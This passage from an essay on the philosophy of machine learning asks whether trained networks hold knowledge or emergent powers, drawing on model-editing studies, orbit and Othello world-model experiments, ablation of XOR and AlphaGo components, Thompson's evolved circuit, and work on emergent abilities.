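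The experiment also counts against Ramsey, Stich and Garon, since it changed one fact largely on its own although the facts share weights. But it does not show where a model stores a fact. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits to other layers often worked just as well as edits to the layers where the tracing method had located the fact. An edit can change the model's answer by altering information that passes through a layer, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

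A model can also use a fact in fewer ways than a person can. Meng and colleagues noted that the link from the Space Needle to Seattle is separate from the link in the other direction, so changing both takes two edits. Gao and colleagues, who argue for keeping knowledge in explicit form, cite other studies in which models could use what they had learned in only one direction, or could hardly retrieve it unless their training data had worded it in varied ways. If there is a common mechanism, it covers fewer cases than we would expect in a person who knows where the Space Needle is.

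Later tests were less favourable to editing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues pointed out that earlier tests had often supplied the correct beginning of an answer while scoring the rest. When a model had to write the whole answer itself, edits succeeded on average 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. The methods failed completely after about a thousand successive edits.

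These failures show that people can't yet change facts in weights cleanly, but they don't show that the facts have no separate effects. Anthropic's experiment of swapping Texas for California inside a model is better evidence on that question because it left the weights alone. The swap changed the answer, so for that prompt we can say which item was responsible. Facts in language models seem to be partly separable, though they overlap too much for anyone to correct one as easily as an assertion in Cyc. The claim that it makes no sense to ask which fact caused an answer is therefore too strong.

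### Orbits without gravity

A model might store facts separately and still have learned little about how the world works. Sceptics suspect that a trained state is mostly shortcuts that work only on data close to the training data. Budding retells a 2019 case in which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier that was good at recognising horses relied on a watermark in the horse photographs. Ordinary testing had not revealed the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same watermark.

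In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a deeper failure of this kind in a network that predicts planetary orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. This figure is easier to reach than it sounds because planets don't move far in a week, but the network's predictions were also much better than repeating the last position.

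Newton's mechanics describes each planet by its position, velocity and mass, and the mass of its star. This description can be used to calculate many quantities besides future positions. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of one such quantity, and trained a copy of the network a little further on each. If the network had organised orbits in Newton's way, the copies should have given similar answers for orbits with similar descriptions. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for nearly identical ones.

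The researchers then tested the network on the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. They gave the network the correct force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, and its answers for the other points were poor. After training it further on thousands of solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fitted the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One of them, cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), doesn't include the distance. When they applied the same search to a simple model that had the true masses and distances, it found Newton's law.

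A planet's mass hardly affects how it moves round a much heavier star, so the network may have had no way to learn it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in both force tests. In the first, they rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. In the larger one, they supplied the correct force at two points on every test orbit. Because the masses stay the same along an orbit, the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance.

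The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished beliefs, which can serve many different purposes, from states of tacit knowledge, which are tied to one kind of task. The orbit network's trained state resembles tacit knowledge in this sense, because it was reliable for predicting positions but of little use for anything else.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the positions were presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random embedding, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly. In its embeddings, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Without reliable positions, the network could not calculate distances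 or a force that depends on them.

In their own experiments, they gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use and checked which quantities could be read from its internal activity with a weighted sum. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect reading.

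| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long record of positions, the networks seemed to fit an ellipse and follow it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. They calculated the force when they had only two positions.

The arithmetic suggests why. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

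Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit at distance 1 from its star, in units where the acceleration there is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. Its last two positions are (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The star's pull subtracts 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987). To be this accurate from only two positions, a network must calculate something very close to the acceleration.

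A transformer can learn Newton's force if the task leaves no easier way to succeed. When the task allowed either method, it learned ellipses, and those networks also made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses was knowledge, and an ellipse is a short and true description of every orbit in the training data, so it is hard to call it a mere shortcut. But it would not help predict a planet's path if a second star passed by. Liu and colleagues suspect that only networks that use forces could cope with situations very unlike their training, but they did not test this.

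Liu and colleagues' experiment is also simpler than the original, with one planet, one time step and a star that always has the same mass. They only read the quantities from the network's activity, and a quantity that can be read this way may play no part in the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues ruled this out for modular addition by removing the frequencies.

### Boards inside game players

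The best-known evidence against the sceptics comes from Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on the move lists of millions of randomly played games. The lists contained only the names of squares, without boards or rules. The network's preferred next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 cases. When the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate rose to only about twice in 10,000, so the network can't have relied on memorised games.

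Li and colleagues then trained small additional networks to predict from the transformer's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. They were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a disc as the other colour, the transformer's moves changed to suit the altered board. The transformer was therefore choosing its moves at least partly by using an internal representation of the board. Players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order, so this representation is also a good example of one structure that serves many inputs, as Davies required. Later that year, Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that they could recover the board from the activity with a simple weighted sum if they described each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

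Later work has supported the finding that the board can be read from the network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board. Later researchers have questioned how a network calculates the board and what else it can do with it. A 2024 post on LessWrong argued that the network probably tracks the board with many local rules, each covering a small area, rather than a single general method.

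Vafa and colleagues applied their own test to Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained the networks further on 100 labelled games, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to other sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. For the four other types of network tested, earlier training on games improved the first score but lowered the second.

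Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks treat boards as equivalent when the same moves are legal on both. When they trained networks to draw the whole board, the drawings often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. A simpler task of theirs shows how this can happen. A walker on a line of five positions can't step left from 1 or right from 5, but the legal steps are the same at 2, 3 and 4. A network that only has to name a legal next step doesn't yet have to distinguish 3 from 4. The difference matters later, because the walker can take two steps right from 3 but only one from 4. But a transformer processes the whole sequence again at every step, so it can work out the position when it becomes relevant.

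The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues looked for the board and found it, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use the board for a new task after a few examples. A network could pass the first test and fail the second, just as someone who walks home without thinking may be unable to draw a map of the route. The second test was also fairly narrow, because it used only sequences that lead towards one position after ten moves. But networks that did better on it were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour has more discs.

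### "Reliable disposition" in place of "knowledge"

The strict reading still fails for digital systems if we replace "knowledge" with "reliable disposition", meaning a tendency to respond correctly over some range of cases. A clerk who follows the printed weights has the same dispositions as the network. If real knowledge also requires beliefs or understanding, and the clerk's printout lacks them, it is hard to see why the network would have them, since the computer running it carries out the same steps as the clerk.

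The compact reading becomes easier to refute, because a shorter program only has to match the network's behaviour and can work differently inside. For the orbit network, a program of about a page could estimate a planet's velocity and the star's pull from recent positions, then apply Newton's law step by step. It would probably match or beat the network, which has 109 million parameters. Another short program can keep track of an Othello board and list the legal moves. In both cases researchers already had the short procedure and used it to generate the training data. Nobody has a short procedure for recognising photographs or for judging a Go position at a glance, so the compact reading has not been refuted there, though it remains a conjecture. If the sceptics are right about shortcuts, however, part of such a trained state consists of special cases that matter only near the training data,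 and a much shorter program might leave them out and perform almost as well.

The practical reading does not depend on whether the trained state counts as knowledge, because the evidence for it is about performance. Stockfish's developers counted points from games between two evaluators without needing to decide whether either knew any chess. But anyone claiming that nobody could have written the better evaluator has to specify where it is better, since a hand-written evaluator would have less to match if the network were reliable only in familiar positions.

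The choice of word matters more for what people expect of a system on new tasks. Someone told that a network knows how planets move might ask it for the force on Mars, but they would have less reason to expect a sensible answer if told only that it reliably predicts positions in solar systems like those in its training data.

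## Whether the whole differs in kind from its parts

Even if every trained component is a procedure, a system built from several of them might be something more. People who call such a system "more than the sum of its parts" may mean that two components together contribute more or less than the sum of their separate contributions. There is plenty of evidence that this often happens, in written systems as well as trained ones. They may instead mean that nobody can work out what the system will do without running it, which philosophers call *weak emergence*. This is plausible for some trained systems but very hard to prove. Or they may mean that the system has powers that its parts and their arrangement do not explain, which is *strong emergence*. There is no good evidence of this in any trained system.

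### XOR from two units

A single unit of the kind that learned OR can't compute XOR, but a network of three can. One unit computes OR, another computes AND (1 only if both inputs are 1), and the output unit outputs 1 if OR − AND > 0.5.

| x1, x2 | OR | AND | OR − AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

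Researchers measure a component's contribution by *ablation*, disabling it and running the rest. Suppose a disabled unit always outputs 0. With both units working, the system gets all four cases right. With OR alone it gets three right, because the output wrongly comes on for (1, 1). With AND alone the output never comes on, so the system gets two right, the same as with neither unit. OR alone adds one correct case, AND alone adds none, and both together add two. The *interaction* is the joint effect minus the separate effects, here 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 case.

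The extra case is easy to explain, because AND is useful only for correcting a mistake that OR makes and can't help when OR is missing. The table explains the system completely, even though the effects are not additive.

The size of an interaction also depends on how the units are disabled, so it is never a fact about the system alone. Many researchers, including the OpenAI group that trained sparse language models, fix a unit at its average output instead of at 0. Over the four cases, the average is 0.75 for OR and 0.25 for AND. If AND is fixed at 0.25, the system still gets three cases right. If OR is fixed at 0.75, the output comes on unless AND is 1, which is also right in three cases. If both are fixed, the difference between them is always 0.5, so the output never comes on and two cases are right. Restoring either unit then adds one correct case and restoring both adds two, so the same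 system has an interaction of zero.

### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson is the usual authority for the idea that large systems differ in kind from their parts. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepts that the same fundamental laws govern everything, including minds, but denies that someone could work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns inside out tens of billions of times a second, so neither shape lasts. A sugar molecule is too large to do this and stays left-handed or right-handed. Chemists therefore need the concept of handedness to describe sugar, though it obeys the same laws as ammonia.

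In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple. He says the whole is more than the sum of the parts in a "pragmatic" sense, because its properties are hard to infer even from full knowledge of the parts and how they interact. He explicitly does not claim that it is more in an "ultimate, metaphysical sense".

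Simon also thought that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*. Their parts form groups, with strong, fast interactions inside each group and weak, slow ones between groups. He compared them to a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the two cubicles in one room are at 20 and 24 degrees and the two next door are at 10 and 14, the rooms soon settle at 22 and 12, and then the whole building drifts slowly towards 17. One needs only the average temperature of each room to forecast tomorrow's temperatures.

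Stockfish is nearly decomposable in much this way. Its evaluator gives the search one number per position, so developers could replace the evaluator and measure the effect. A trained network's internals may not divide so neatly, because nobody designed them in modules.

### Behaviour that only running the system reveals

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) makes the claim about prediction precise. It defines weak emergence for systems whose parts change according to fixed rules. A large-scale feature of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulating the system step by step.

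Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a live cell survives if two or three were. A pattern of five live cells called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can predict without a simulation that an undisturbed glider will move a million cells in four million steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris irregularly, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run it. It doesn't, because after 1,103 steps only still pieces, blinking pieces and six gliders flying away remain.

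Bedau's definition of weak emergence requires that no shortcut exists, whether or not anyone has looked for one. Ordinary arithmetic predicts the answers of the network that adds modulo 113, so the network doesn't qualify, though it may seem that one would have to run it to get them. Somebody might well have called its behaviour weakly emergent before Nanda and colleagues worked out what such networks do. People usually can't predict a large language model's answer without running it, but there might be a shortcut that nobody has found. Bedau also mentions a looser version, for features that one could derive without simulation but only with more steps than a human could grasp. Large networks seem likely to meet that condition.

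Weak emergence would not distinguish trained systems from written ones, because short written programs can be as hard to predict as anything training produces. The rule of Life fits in a sentence, yet people have shown how to build logic gates, and from those a computer, out of its gliders. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the need for simulation isn't enough for emergence, and that the large-scale behaviour must also have a compressed description. Without that condition, behaviour that merely looks like noise could count as emergent. Finzi and colleagues studied cellular automata that illustrate the difference. Networks learned nothing from rule 30's output but a great deal from rule 54's.

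Bedau takes his definition of strong emergence from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor. A strongly emergent property depends on the properties of the parts, but no part has it, and it is not just a matter of how the parts are arranged. It also influences the parts directly, in a way that their effects on one another can't explain. Bedau grants that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". He points out that defenders of strong emergence kept citing the same old papers by the neuroscientist Roger Sperry and by Polanyi as scientific support.

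If a network running on a digital computer had strongly emergent powers, they would have to change some number in memory in a way that the program and the earlier numbers don't determine. Engineers routinely look for such changes, because they would be hardware faults. A clerk working through such a network's printed weights would sometimes get a different answer from the machine, and nobody has reported this.

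### Taking AlphaGo apart

In 2016, DeepMind published ratings for versions of AlphaGo with some components switched off. The policy network suggests promising moves, the value network estimates who will win from a position, and rollouts estimate this by quickly playing the game out with a much simpler program. Every version had five seconds per move and the same hardware.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
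|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

In the version that has only rollouts, adding the policy network gains 959 points and adding the value network gains 620, a total of 1,579. Adding both gains only 1,433, so the interaction is −146. In the version that has only the value network, adding the policy network gains 522 and adding rollouts gains 422, a total of 944, but adding both gains 1,235, an interaction of +291. In the version that has only the policy network, the interaction is −186. This is because that version can't judge the positions a search would reach, so it plays without looking ahead. Adding either the value network or rollouts also enables search, so the sum of their separate gains counts the benefit of search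 twice.

Elo isn't a linear scale of strength, so these numbers shouldn't be taken too literally. The formula used for Stockfish's test games converts a rating difference into an expected share of the points. Here are the four versions with rollouts against two imaginary opponents.

| Networks | Elo | Against a 2,000 player | Against a 3,000 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1,457 | 4% | 0.01% |
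| policy | 2,416 | 92% | 3% |
| value | 2,077 | 61% | 0.5% |
| both | 2,890 | 99% | 35% |
| Interaction | −146 | −49 percentage points | +31 percentage points |

Either of AlphaGo's two networks is nearly enough alone against the weaker opponent, so adding the other helps little, but neither achieves much alone against the stronger one. The choice of opponent can therefore make AlphaGo look like more or less than the sum of its parts.

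A single rating per program is only an approximation. The ratings imply that the version with the policy network and rollouts should win 80 per cent of its games against the version with both networks and no rollouts, but it won 61 per cent. A component's value also depends on hardware. In a separate test with two seconds per move, the full program's rating fell from 2,890 with eight graphics processors to 2,181 with one, a bigger drop than removing the value network caused.

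*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives ratings for AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. Its network alone, always playing the move it rated highest, reached 3,055. With search, it reached 5,185. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone could expect to win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. To establish an interaction between the network and the search, one would have to subtract from this gap what the same search adds to a player with no trained network, but the tournament included no such player.

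The network's 3,055 points also reflect search, because the network, like Stockfish's evaluator, learned partly by predicting the results of searches. Search still helps even after this training. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open version of the system, reports that doubling the amount of search added about 200 Elo to the final model.

Silver and colleagues also combined AlphaGo's two networks into one that did both jobs. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves, but the program that used it was about 600 Elo stronger. They attribute the gain partly to faster computation but mainly to the network having to form a representation that served both purposes. Nobody could have learned from testing the network alone that the program would improve while move prediction got worse.

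### A circuit that used unconnected cells

AlphaGo's components communicate only through channels that its programmers wrote. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a trained system whose components used other channels. Thompson used a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections are set by bits in memory. An evolutionary algorithm set the 1,800 bits that controlled a block of 10 × 10 cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, which many people thought couldn't be done. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts a tenth of a millisecond or more.

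The algorithm kept 50 configurations at a time and tested each on the real chip for five seconds. After about 4,100 generations, the output was steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. Thompson then ruled out the cells he could hold at a constant value without harming the circuit, and 32 cells remained.

Some of the cells that mattered had no path of connections to the output, yet holding one of them constant made the circuit much worse. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. He also found cells in one corner whose effects were too small to detect one cell at a time, but holding all of them constant did noticeable damage.

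Later tests showed that when the input goes high, all measurable activity in the circuit stops within about 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the circuit responds according to how long the input was high. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this behaviour.

Thompson's evolved circuit is probably the best example of a trained system that its diagram does not explain. But the diagram is incomplete, since it leaves out heat, stray capacitance and the power lines. Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, and the boundary between the frequencies it could distinguish shifted, as one would expect if its timing depended on the electrical properties of the silicon. When he loaded the best configuration into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and 100 more generations of evolution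 restored perfect performance. So the whole depends closely on its physical parts and on interactions that nobody had listed, which is very different from having powers of its own.

The circuit's 1,800 bits can be written down in a few lines, but copying them to another chip doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, so the bits don't contain all of the trained state. This is unusual, since the weights of an ordinary network give the same answers on any digital computer, apart from rounding. That is because, as Thompson explains, chip designers divide a system into parts and restrict how they interact in order to understand it. The evolutionary algorithm didn't need those restrictions, because it didn't depend on understanding the circuit.

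### Neurons that share work

Restricting the hardware does not keep the components of a network separate. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They could better describe the activity of the model's 512 neurons as a mixture of more than 4,000 features, most of which had a recognisable meaning.

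A year earlier, another Anthropic group had shown with toy networks why training produces this. Suppose one unit has to store two features with strengths x1 and x2, neither of which is ever negative. The unit can store h = x1 − x2. The network can then recover x1 as h when h is positive and 0 otherwise, and recover x2 the same way from −h. This works perfectly when only one feature is present, but if both have strength 1, h is 0 and both are lost. If each feature is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, then in 10,000 cases at least one is present about 199 times and both are present about once, so sharing the unit saves space and seldom causes an error.

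Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argued in 2025 that language models store features this way on a large scale, and that reduced overlap between features helps explain why wider models make better predictions. But if the toy example is a good guide, two features can share a neuron and still have effects that add up on nearly every input.

A more serious obstacle to adding up effects is that components compensate for one another. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end. When they disabled all these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads copied the name instead. In 2023 a DeepMind group found similar compensation between whole layers and called it the Hydra effect. Their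 models had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units and would have been an obvious reason for backups to develop.

The opposite of the XOR example occurs when either of two attention heads is enough for a task. The model then fails at the task only if both are disabled, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither does anything.

Some of the compensation may happen without a backup system. A language model rescales its activity before choosing a word, so when one head's contribution disappears, the others can grow. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda estimated in 2024 that this rescaling restores up to 30 per cent of a disabled head's direct effect. They found compensation in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

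Some components also have no substitute. Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that setting just one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero destroyed the model's ability to write sensible text. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm.

### Effects that do add up

Despite this sharing and compensation, components' effects can sometimes be added up. Harshay Shah, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry tested this in 2024 with image classifiers and language models. They disabled small random sets of components many times, recorded how an output changed, and gave each component a score so that the sum of the scores predicted the change. The largest classifier had more than 80,000 components. The sums predicted the effects of disabling new random sets fairly well.

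This is good evidence that many effects roughly add up, at least while most of the network is still working. But a good additive fit can hide an interaction. The XOR system gets 2 cases right with neither unit, 3 with only OR, 2 with only AND, and 4 with both. The best additive rule starts from 1.75 and adds 1.5 for OR and 0.5 for AND, so it predicts 1.75, 3.25, 2.25 and 3.75. These predictions account for 91 per cent of the variance, even though AND does nothing without OR.

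Changes to weights can also add up. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues further trained copies of one pretrained image model on different tasks. They subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights, then added the differences for several tasks to the original weights. The combined model kept on average about 99 per cent of the separate copies' accuracy with two tasks and about 91 per cent with eight, so the changes interfered with one another only a little.

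It was unclear for some time whether this would work as well for large language models. In 2025, Oğuz Kağan Hitit, Leander Girrbach and Zeynep Akata compared six ways of merging them, using four base models with twelve specialised versions of each. Only plain addition of this kind reliably improved the results. More elaborate methods, some designed to prevent interference, usually made the models worse.

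Merging depends on a common starting point. Suppose somebody writes the XOR network twice, with the OR unit first in one copy and the AND unit first in the other. The weights into the output unit are 1 and −1 in the first copy and −1 and 1 in the second. Both copies get all four cases right, but the averaged weights are 0 and 0, so the merged network's output unit never turns on and it gets only two cases right. Copies of the same pretrained model avoid this problem because their units are still mostly in the same order.

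Weights that were not trained can also be tightly coupled. In Lehmann's experiment, language models wrote networks' weights directly, and tiny random changes seriously damaged those networks. If non-additive effects made a system different in kind from a procedure, these networks would be different in kind too, even though they are as close to a written procedure as a network can be.

### Sudden abilities in language models

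AI researchers usually call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' gradual improvement. This meaning, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, differs from the three distinguished so far. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that most of the hundred or so papers surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with such jumps.

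A standard example is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring, which here counts an answer only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p³. That makes p about 22, 43 and 93 per cent for the three models.

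Per tenfold increase in size, the score for whole answers rises about three times as fast between the two larger models as between the two smaller ones, while the score for single digits rises somewhat more slowly. On this assumption, the models were improving steadily, and the jump in the whole-answer score came from cubing the single-digit score.

That doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on some tests stay at the level of guessing until a model's general prediction error falls below a certain value, even with a measure that gives partial credit. Others think that larger models are mainly better at using the examples and instructions in a prompt. If so, many seemingly separate jumps would be part of one fairly predictable improvement. An abrupt jump in performance can also hide gradual change inside a network, as it did in networks trained on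 modular addition.

Krakauer and colleagues think this dispute cannot settle whether a system shows emergence, because a sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A program may fail completely until somebody writes the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that improvement emergent. For emergence, they require a new and simpler description of what happens inside the system, using a few variables that predict its behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Their model is fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows from quantities such as pressure and leaves out the separate molecules.

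They list five conditions, some of which usually hold when scientists speak of emergence:

- adding more components of the same kind produces a new organisation;
- the system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes;
- the system makes use of compressed representations inside itself;
- it acquires a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities;
- what it learned for one task helps with different ones.

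Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence by their source. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts with simple interactions produce something complex, as atoms of silicon and oxygen produce a quartz crystal that generates a voltage under pressure. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes from a rich environment. Language models are of this second kind because they learn from enormous amounts of text. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call an ability emergent if training on text effectively programmed it into the model, and the case for emergence weakens the more of the world that text already describes. Test scores can't settle whether an ability is emergent, so researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

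They find the claims about internal models of the world the most suggestive of those they review. They count the Othello network as a possible case of compression, but caution that its internal representation of the board may be a collection of local rules and find only weak evidence that the network uses it. The second reservation seems too strong, because altering that representation changed the network's moves.

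Krakauer and colleagues also deny that a collection of abilities, however impressive, amounts to intelligence, since a calculator has many abilities too. They define intelligence as solving many problems with a few ideas that one can adapt and explain briefly. People teach mathematics by explaining such ideas, not by copying synapses. The conclusion depends partly on how they define intelligence, and a language model that correctly follows an unfamiliar instruction meets part of the definition. But defining it this way links emergence to the question of what somebody can write down.

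The networks that best meet Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence are ones that researchers have already interpreted. For example, angles on a circle explain how networks do modular addition, and Huang and colleagues recovered a three-line program from ten different networks. Both descriptions capture what matters and omit the individual weights. The compact reading is most clearly false in these cases, because a trained system that is emergent in this sense has a short, higher-level description that somebody can find and write as a procedure. If a network has no such description because it has only absorbed the details of its data, the compact reading may be true of it, but Krakauer and colleagues would then say that nothing has emerged.
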